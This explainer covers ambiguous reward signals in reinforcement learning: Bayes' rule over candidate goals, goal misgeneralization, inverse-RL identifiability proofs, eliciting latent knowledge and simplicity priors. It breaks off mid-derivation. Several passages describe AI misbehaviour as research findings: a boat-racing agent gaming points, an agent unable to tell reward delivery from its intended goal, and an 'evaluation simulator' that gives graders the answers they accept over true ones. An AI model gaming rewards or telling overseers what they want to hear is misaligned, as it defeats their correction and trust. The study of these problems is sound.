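# Inferring the Intended Goal from an Ambiguous Reward Signal

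## How one reward signal can fit several goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers train a system by sending it a number, the *reward*, after it acts. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Designers choose rewards to represent something they want, such as a delivered parcel or a correct answer. A reward signal is *ambiguous* when pursuing any of several goals would have earned the same rewards throughout training. The signal alone does not show which of these goals the designer intended. The same problem arises when a program learns from labelled examples instead of rewards.

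The best-known illustration is a story about tanks. An army wants a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a wood with tanks in it and the same wood without them. They train the network on some of the photographs, and it sorts the rest correctly. Then they take new photographs, and the network fails. Someone eventually notices that they had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on an overcast one, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

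The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree on almost every detail, including which pictures were sunny. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The most likely source is a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making at a Los Angeles meeting in the early 1960s. He suggested that a network shown there had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and nobody seems to have checked whether he was right. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a tank recognizer in those years, but Kanal remembered it as a success, and a report from the project describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images.

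The fable is still useful as a thought experiment. Holding back some of the pictures did not help the researchers, because those pictures came from the same two days, so "tank" and "sunshine" gave the same answer on every one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints a 1992 telling by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. They doubted that "failure to generalize" was the right description, because one could equally say that the network had used a different definition all along. They compared the case to the "continue this sequence" puzzles in intelligence tests. Each puzzle has more than one possible answer, and people settle on the same one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

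### A parcel robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels. At every house in training, a red mat fills the doorstep, and nothing else in sight is red. The designer wants the robot to leave parcels on the mat. A camera watches the front of the house, and when the camera's software records a delivery, it sends the robot a reward. Parcels left on the mat always earn the reward, while those left on the pavement or in the flower bed earn nothing.

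The robot is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* sets out the standard framework, in which the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible, but the framework doesn't specify what makes the reward high or low. Ambiguity arises when the reward is meant to represent something other than itself.

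*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents the usual mathematical model of such problems, which provides several more terms. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the world. A *policy* gives the probability of each action the agent might take in each state at each moment. A *world model* contains everything except the rewards: the possible states, the possible actions, and the chance that a given action leads from one state to another. The *training environment* is the world in which rewards shape the policy, here the houses with a red mat on the doorstep. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is of a kind that training did not include, such as a house whose mat has blown into the garden.

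At least four goals fit every reward the robot has received: leave the parcel "on the mat", "by the door", "on something red", or "where the camera records a delivery". Each is a *consistent explanation* of the rewards. "On the mat" is the *intended goal*, or *intended concept*, and the other three are *proxies*, which match it in training but can differ from it elsewhere. The *candidate set* contains all the goals that a learner can represent and consider, so a robot with a black-and-white camera would not have "on something red" in its set. The house with the blown-away mat is a *distinguishing case* because "on the mat" and "by the door" require different behaviour there.

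Under the strict definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the conditions available for training. This is why the mat has to fill the doorstep. If there were bare stone beside it, the robot might have left a parcel there and received no reward, which would have ruled out "by the door".

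### What Bayes' rule does with the rewards

Bayes' rule gives the degree to which evidence should shift belief between candidates:

P(goal | rewards) = P(rewards | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(rewards)

Here P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of a candidate goal before seeing the rewards. P(rewards | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of these rewards if that goal were the true one. Dividing by P(rewards), the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidates, makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

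Suppose the priors are 0.5 for "on the mat", 0.3 for "by the door", 0.15 for "on something red" and 0.05 for "where the camera records a delivery". The robot leaves a parcel on the mat and receives its reward. The reward was certain under all four goals, so every likelihood is 1 and the probabilities don't change. Another 10,000 identical runs wouldn't change them. Noise makes no difference either. If the camera misses one delivery in a hundred, all four likelihoods fall to 0.99 and the common factor cancels.

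The robot therefore needs a run on which the candidate goals predict different rewards, not just more runs. Even a small difference in their predictions would add up over many runs. If one candidate predicted the reward with probability 0.99 and another with 0.98, a thousand rewarded runs would multiply the odds in favor of the first by more than 25,000.

Somebody moves the mat to the far end of the porch, still in view of the camera. The robot leaves a parcel on it and receives a reward. If the goal were "by the door", there would have been no reward, so that goal's likelihood is 0 and it drops out. The remaining numerators are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.7, gives the new probabilities. In a later run, the robot leaves a parcel on a red blanket and receives no reward, which also rules out "on something red".

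| Candidate goal | Prior | After 10,000 more identical runs | After one rewarded run with the mat moved | After one unrewarded run on a red blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| By the door | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| On something red | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Where the camera records a delivery | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The run with the moved mat rules out "by the door" almost as firmly even if the camera sometimes makes mistakes. If one reward in a hundred is wrong, the run lowers the probability of "by the door" from 0.3 to about 0.004.

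In the last row, unlike the others, the relative probabilities don't change. "On the mat" is ten times as probable as the camera candidate at both the start and the end. Every reward passes through the camera's software, so a reward arrives exactly when the camera has recorded a delivery. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed this problem for an idealized agent and found that it can never distinguish the message from the thing the message refers to. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased its designers, and no observation can refute that.

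### Agents that interpret rewards and networks that rewards shape

Some proposed agents reason about what a reward means, as the reasoner in the calculation above does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer who never thought of lava rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. In a training world without lava, a reward function that penalizes lava produces the same behaviour as one that doesn't, so the robot should consider that its designer may have meant either.

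Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as fallible but competent. In their model, the better the behaviour a reward function produces in training, judged by the true goal, the more likely the designer is to have written it. A single parameter sets how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which goals the designer might have had.

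In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends a similar view of natural minds, comparing reward to sight. A signal from the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. On this view, reward signals are likewise evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is trying to estimate. The estimate settles on the true value only if the signal is not systematically misleading. For example, sweetness is a poor guide for a creature whose real goal is to eat healthily.

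An agent that keeps several candidate goals in mind has options when it meets a case that distinguishes between them. If the doormat has blown away, a parcel robot that kept all four candidates in mind could carry the mat back to the doorstep and leave the parcel on it, which satisfies all four. It could also report the ambiguity and ask, as some researchers propose.

Most neural networks are trained by scoring their behaviour and adjusting their internal numbers to raise the score, and nothing in this procedure requires a network to consider what the score was for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of those numbers that both perform well on the training data but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Which one training produces depends on *inductive biases*, the kinds of solution that the network and the training method favour in advance,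 and on accidents such as the random starting values. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a network received correct rewards in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in situations outside the training distribution. A much-cited experimental example uses the video game CoinRun. Shah and colleagues attribute goals based on behaviour alone, so a "goal" in this sense need not be explicitly represented anywhere inside the network.

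Training loosely resembles Bayes' rule. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motivation gains influence in a network to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Among motivations that do equally well, the outcome depends on "implicit priors", such as the habits a language model picked up from text before any rewards arrived, or how compactly the network can encode a motive. If the parcel robot's priors are read as frequencies, then about fifty of a hundred robots trained from different random starts would end up delivering to the mat and thirty to the door. The analogy is rough, because training usually stops well short of the best-scoring behaviour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which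 might matter most.

Knowing what somebody meant is different from aiming at it, and the two are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic begins, the assistant may know that she would prefer video calls but still book restaurant tables, because the goal it learned in training was "schedule meetings in restaurants". Deciding which goal it would be correct to infer from a set of rewards is a matter of weighing evidence, whereas the goal a learner will in fact acquire depends on its network and training method, and much of that can be settled only by experiment.

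### Ambiguous rewards and wrong rewards

An ambiguous reward, like the parcel robot's, is correct but doesn't show which goal the designer intended. Every reward in training went to behaviour the designer wanted, so there is no mistake to correct, and the trouble starts only when the situation changes. A wrong reward goes to behaviour the designer doesn't want, during training itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example, an agent in a boat-racing game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Better training on that reward would only have made the agent better at looping.

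Friedl and colleagues describe a case in which the feedback is ambiguous even though every label is right. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the labels fit "whether the code is correct" and "what the engineer would say" equally well. The two differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, because the engineer would label that code correct.

It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred in a real system. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that the reward signal was ambiguous. If training contained few harmful questions, then "give an informative answer" fitted the rewards as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may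 have rewarded answers like that one. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which kind of failure it was.

The two problems also occur together in the cases that could resolve an ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that needs the reward to be reliable in cases that distinguish the candidate goals, and acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. This is to be expected, since a designer who never pictured a situation has probably not checked what the reward function does there. Suppose a passer-by holds a photograph of a delivered parcel up to the parcel robot's camera, and the software sends a reward. The camera candidate predicts this reward and "on the mat" does not, so a robot that trusts every reward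 completely would discard the intended goal and keep the proxy.

### What the evidence has to settle

A goal is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would be enough to determine it. The parcel robot's goal is not identifiable from ordinary deliveries. Moving the mat and laying out a red blanket narrowed the candidates considerably, but no run of any kind ruled out the camera candidate, so which goals the data can exclude depends partly on how the reward reaches the learner.

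In the example, only the priors distinguished between the remaining goals, and those priors were stipulated. Real learners have their own preferences. They prefer simple rules, features that stand out in the input, and whatever earlier training made familiar. An agent that reasons about its designer can also make assumptions about what such a person is likely to want. Nothing guarantees that any of these preferences favours the intended goal.

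A candidate set is *misspecified* if it does not contain the intended goal. Suppose the designer cared only that parcels stay out of the rain, and the mat happened to lie under the porch roof. Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability among the four goals on the list. After the rewarded run at the far end of the porch, which is also under the roof, the robot's confidence in "on the mat" would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, although the designer never cared about the mat.

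## Proofs about what training data cannot settle

Even if the intended goal is in the candidate set and the data are unlimited, several goals may still fit. Mathematicians can often prove which ones, and the answer depends on the kind of data. The parcel robot receives reward values for what it does, but another learner might watch an expert or be told which of two attempts people prefer.

Most of the proofs concern watching an expert. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A constant reward function always qualifies. It gives the same reward everywhere, so any behaviour is optimal, including carrying every parcel to the mat. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*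 notes that researchers often use this example to show that the problem is ill-posed.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the chances of moving between states under the policy, and P_a contains the same chances if the agent takes action a. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that no single action would improve on the policy's choice in any state.

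If every entry of R is 0, the left side is 0 for any policy, so the condition holds. Many other reward functions also satisfy the inequalities. The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions that do, and each is consistent with the observed behaviour. Watching the expert in another environment adds inequalities, which can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

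Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*, and they include the constant reward function under the same term. No series of experiments can rule that function out, but an observer can set it aside by assuming that the agent wants something.

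The harmful kind, *experimental unidentifiability*, arises when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would produce different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, also carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding. In a further maze, the agent goes to y instead of x because x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

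They also measured how accurately the reward can be estimated from a single maze. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of a standard method, the estimated reward was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

### Potential shaping and redistribution

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identify, for each kind of data, every change to the reward function that would leave the data the same. They treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions consistent with the data serve that purpose equally well. Two of these changes to the reward function have very different consequences when the environment's *dynamics* (the probabilities that an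 action in one state leads to each possible next state) change.

*Potential shaping* gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the garden gate has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, the parcel robot collects a bonus on reaching the gate and pays it back on leaving. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

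[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. The robot can't change where it starts, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so potential shaping remains harmless in a new environment, provided the discount factor stays the same.

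*Redistribution* over successor states moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a house has a parcel chute that drops parcels into the hall or the cellar with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to the hall and 0 to the cellar, and another does the reverse. Using the chute has an average reward of 0.5 under both. If leaving the parcel with a neighbour has a reward of 0.6 under both, an expert will choose the neighbour in either case, so we cannot infer from the expert's behaviour which reward function is correct.

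Then somebody repairs the chute, and 90% of parcels now land in the hall. The chute is worth 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second, so the robot should use the chute under the first but still go to the neighbour under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the error has no limit. Wherever the odds change, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment. For example, rewards of −12.625 for the hall and 13.625 for the cellar also average 0.5 at even odds, but they average −10 at 90:10. Knowing that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would narrow the chute's possible value after the repair to between 0.1 and 0.9, still too wide a range to settle the choice.

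The theorem requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can cause errors when the dynamics change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, for such rewards, an expert's behaviour under fixed dynamics identifies the reward function up to a potential. But a reward for using the chute can't vary with where the parcel lands, so it can include only the average potential of the hall and the cellar at the training odds. If the hall has a potential of 1 and the cellar 0, that average is 0.5. After the repair the average is 0.9, but the reward still includes 0.5, so the added potential terms no longer cancel and the robot undervalues the chute by 0.4γ.

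### Reward values, demonstrations and comparisons

Reward values are the most direct evidence. A learner that saw the parcel land in the hall and received a 1 would know that leaving it there is rewarded. Skalse and colleagues show that if the learner sees the exact total for every run that is possible in training, it still cannot determine two things, a potential that is 0 at the start and the rewards for *transitions* (steps from one state to another) that no run reaches. The parcel robot has the second problem, because no ordinary delivery reaches a house whose mat has blown away, so the rewards there can be anything.

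Demonstrations contain less information. A perfect expert shows only which actions are best, so its behavior cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions best. An expert who sometimes chooses a worse action can reveal more, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one action is than another. Under two common models of such noisy experts, the only remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards for transitions that the expert cannot reach.

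Noise helps with comparisons too. In a common model, a person who compares two pieces of behaviour picks the better one with a probability that depends on the gap between their total rewards. With the model's noise parameter set to 1, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. An infallible judge would always choose correctly, so a learner would find out the order but not the size of the gap. It could learn that the hall is better than the neighbour and the neighbour better than the cellar, but not whether a 50/50 chance of the hall or the cellar is better than the neighbour.

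| Unlimited data from training | What remains open | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward for every possible run | Shaping that leaves totals unchanged; rewards for unreached transitions | When new transitions become reachable |
| A perfect expert's full policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best | When the dynamics change |
| A noisy expert's full policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | When the dynamics change |
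| Infallible comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, much of their relative size; rewards for impossible transitions | Even in training, if outcomes are uncertain |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions | When those transitions become possible |

Most of these sources are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment that supplied the data. The main exception is infallible comparisons. The results assume that the learner has the right model of the expert or judge, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit these models exactly. An irrational expert poses a further problem, because the learner must separate the expert's goals from their mistakes.

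### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Watching the same noisy expert before and after the chute's repair would resolve the ambiguity. Let h be the reward for the hall and c the reward for the cellar. If the expert's choices show that the chute is worth 0.5 at even odds, then 0.5h + 0.5c = 0.5. If they show that it is worth 0.9 after the repair, then 0.9h + 0.1c = 0.9. Only h = 1 and c = 0 satisfy both equations. A chute with three outlets would require a third set of odds.

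When rewards depend only on the state and the action, two environments can be enough regardless of the number of outcomes. A wrong reward function fits a noisy expert's behaviour in both environments only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term in each. There must be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state s and action a,

γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state s′ in the two environments. Equal constants always satisfy this equation. If nothing else does, the demonstrations identify the reward function up to an added constant, which is harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several proofs that two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, and goes on to study how a learner should choose them. Full identification isn't always necessary. The survey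 *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will transfer if the matrices of transition odds in the training environments are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Which environments a learner is taught in matters more than how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where perfect demonstrations in the first rule out every reward function that demonstrations in the second would, and others too. A learner taught in the first can therefore act well in both, while one taught only in the second may fail in the first.

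An observer who can design any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can hold many such choices, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state. About ten experiments find the best of a thousand states, and another ten find the worst. The procedure then offers a choice between staying in an intermediate state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds of the gamble seven times locates every state's reward to within 1% of the full range. Amin and Singh consider this freedom unrealistic, because a real experimenter can move the walls of a maze but can't make one step carry the agent to the opposite corner.

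### Acting on a set of reward functions

If no further environments are available, more demonstrators may still narrow the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect experts, each with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. The method keeps only the reward functions compatible with all of these limits, so the set never grows as data arrive. One of the paper's guarantees does not require a near-optimal expert, provided that the experts' behaviour covers enough of the environment. But the method then recovers only the feasible set that a perfect expert would have left, which is itself ambiguous.

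A learner that has to act anyway needs a rule for choosing. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three approaches. Best-case methods take any feasible reward function and act on it. Worst-case methods minimize the largest possible *regret*, the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best policy's. On-average methods minimize the average regret over the feasible set.

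The repaired chute shows how they differ. Suppose the learner saw only the even odds and knows that the rewards for the hall and the cellar are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The neighbour is worth 0.6.

- A best-case method might settle on the reward function that pays only for the hall and use the chute. If only the cellar pays, it earns 0.1 when it could have had 0.6.
- A worst-case method notes that always using the chute risks a regret of 0.5 and always choosing the neighbour risks 0.3. If it may choose at random, it will use the chute three times in eight, which limits its expected regret to about 0.19.
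- An on-average method that treats every division of the reward as equally likely values the chute at 0.5 and chooses the neighbour.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, and they show that it requires only one round of planning. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, so its average over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function, which they call the *centroid*. That average depends on how likely each reward function is assumed to be. Treating all reward functions within fixed limits as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's. They instead treat all policies as equally likely before seeing any demonstration. This removes that bias, but it is still an assumption, and a real expert may have been far more likely to want some things than others.

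In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) propose a minimax method for carrying a learned reward function into a new environment. "Minimax" describes how the method solves its equations and does not refer to the worst feasible reward function. A convention, such as fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy, removes the ambiguity beforehand. The method then solves the equations for the old and new environments together, which makes the result less sensitive to estimation errors in the old one. This is useful if the convention selects the right reward function, but otherwise more data will produce a more precise estimate of a wrong one.

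### Honest answers and simulated evaluations

Training might reliably produce the intended goal even if an ideal observer could not tell it apart from another goal. Friedl and colleagues examine this possibility for *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means training a question-answering system to report what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. During training, a *grader*, the person or process that scores the answers, rewards each answer that matches the grader's own best guess. An *honest reporter* gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the grader to accept.

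The argument starts from a training environment that is ambiguous between the training objective, U, and another goal, Ũ, so the same policies are best for both throughout training. Friedl and colleagues add that the goals *substantially diverge* if, in some other conditions, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. Their Lemma 1 then follows in four steps:

1. Consider an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under all conditions, both in training and outside it.
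2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent also acts optimally for U throughout training.
3. By assumption, training may produce any agent that acts optimally for U in training, so it may produce this one.
4. In the conditions where the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U, which is goal misgeneralization.

One of the two theorems about honesty applies the lemma to a grader who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. "Give the true answer" and "give the grader's answer" earn the same rewards in training but lead to different answers when the grader is wrong, so training may produce a model that does the second, the evaluation simulator.

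The other theorem concerns a grader whose mistakes in training are predictable. If an engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug seven times in ten, a system that recognizes the bug is rewarded with probability 0.7 for calling the code correct and 0.3 for calling it incorrect. Every agent that is fully capable by the standard of the training reward will therefore give the false answer. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because an engineer who misjudges one piece of code in ten with no pattern still rewards the honest answer nine times in ten. This theorem shows what a fully capable agent must do when rewards are wrong, while the theorem about a faultless grader shows only what may happen when rewards are ambiguous.

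The proof depends on the third step of the lemma. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if it may output either of them "for all the developers know". The two goals earn equal rewards, but training may not be equally likely to produce agents that pursue them. A network's inductive biases might lead to the honest reporter in 999 runs out of 1,000, or in only one. The theorem would hold in both cases, as long as the developers could not rule out the simulator.

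According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour could guarantee an honest agent. The theorem is narrower because its proof assumes indifference. Without that assumption, a strategy could reward behaviour alone and still reliably favour honesty because of the network it trains. Requiring greater capability wouldn't help, since both agents are fully capable in training. Developers would need evidence about which agent their method favours, or feedback on something other than answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to supply such feedback.

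### Predicting a trained agent from its behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much developers could learn about which agent they have by watching it after training. An observer sees an agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. They assume that the agent maximizes some measured outcome according to its own world model, which correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment. They first assume that the observer also knows which outcome that is.

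In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients' blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% have the higher one. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at the higher level. Among the 40% who were already at that level, everyone given treatment 1 did well. The other 60% have never been observed at that level, so the AI may expect anywhere from none to all of them to do well, and its expected success rate for treatment 1 could be anything from 40% to 100%. Under treatment 0, half of the 40% did well, which gives a range from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the observations but lead the AI to opposite choices.

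Under their general theorem, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative's worst case is better than that decision's best case. The range between worst and best case is narrower if the new situation was more common in the original environment. If 90% of patients had already had the higher blood pressure, each range would be ten percentage points wide. Observations from several environments narrow the ranges further. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen.

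Uncertainty about the agent's goal widens the ranges. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical AI is maximizing its own internal notion of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. When the observer knew the goal, the AI's expected advantage from choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Now the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. The 90% figure has to come from outside the behavioural data, because the observer never sees the AI's internal notion of health.

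## Theory of simplicity as a way to choose between explanations

When several goals fit all the data, choosing between them requires another criterion, and the usual proposal is simplicity. *Occam's razor* is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Applied to ambiguous rewards, it can mean either that a network will tend to acquire the simplest goal that fits its rewards, or that a goal's simplicity is a reason to think the designer intended it.

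The prediction can be right even if the claim about evidence is wrong. If "on something red" is easier for the parcel robot's network to encode than "on the mat", the robot may well learn to look for red things, whatever the company wanted.

### Counting bits

In 1965 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it:

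K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program written in 0s and 1s, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of a string of one million ones, which is simple because a short program prints it. The shortest program for a random string has to spell it out bit by bit. The complexity of a goal or any other object is the complexity of a string that describes it. No program can calculate K in general, so researchers approximate it with practical compression methods. *Description length* is the broader term for the number of bits needed to describe an object in a chosen code.

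Ray Solomonoff had already turned program length into a prior. He gave each program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. Conversely, a prior of 0.5 corresponds to a length of 1 bit, and a prior of 0.05 to about 4.3 bits. The priors stipulated for the parcel robot therefore amount to a code in which "on the mat" is 3.3 bits shorter than "where the camera records a delivery".

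### Grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much simplicity depends on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes his example. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but an emerald first examined after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

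In English, "green" looks simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise, speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise". To them, the definition of "green" would be the one with an arbitrary date. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, and no rule of grammar or meaning makes either one simpler.

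Some grue-like goals also fit every reward the parcel robot received, such as "on the mat at houses visited in training, and in the flower bed everywhere else". This goal was missing from the list of four candidates only because it looks contrived to someone who thinks in English.

Supporters of Kolmogorov's definition can point to the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

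|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), this seems reassuring because the choice of language changes the priors by a limited amount, so enough data will eventually override it. But the constant can be very large. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, a change of language could reverse the order of two concepts that differ by 900 bits. Observations at time t will eventually distinguish "green" from "grue", but the parcel robot's ordinary deliveries never distinguish its candidate goals, so the order the language gives them will last throughout training.

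Hutter considered the search for "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction. Seventeen years later, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), by Tom Sterkenburg, still describes the subjective choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that any policy in any environment can be optimal by Solomonoff's standard on some machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that practical approximations can't rescue the theory, because no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour on which the reassurance about language depends.

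Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" to make predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" takes precedence. Entrenchment is a reasonable guide to what a designer meant, because designers mostly choose goals from the concepts they already use, and a goal that is short in their language is more likely to be one they would choose. But entrenchment is evidence about people's language, and a network's may be quite different. What counts as short for a network depends on its architecture and earlier training.

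The choice of language is less of a problem for the prediction about learners, because the relevant language is the learner's own and experimenters can measure what is simple in it.

### When a network should switch from one concept to another

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which concept a network will learn from a given amount of data. Imagine sending somebody the labels for N training examples when they already have the inputs. You could first send a model p that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information the recipient needs to get every label right. The total cost in bits is

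J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the length of the model's description. The sum runs over the training examples, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for input x. A label takes 0 bits to encode if the model gives it a probability of 1, and 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half.

On average, the cost of a label has two parts. One is the randomness in the labels that no model could remove, which is the same for every model and so drops out of the comparison. The other is the excess caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. That leaves

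total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

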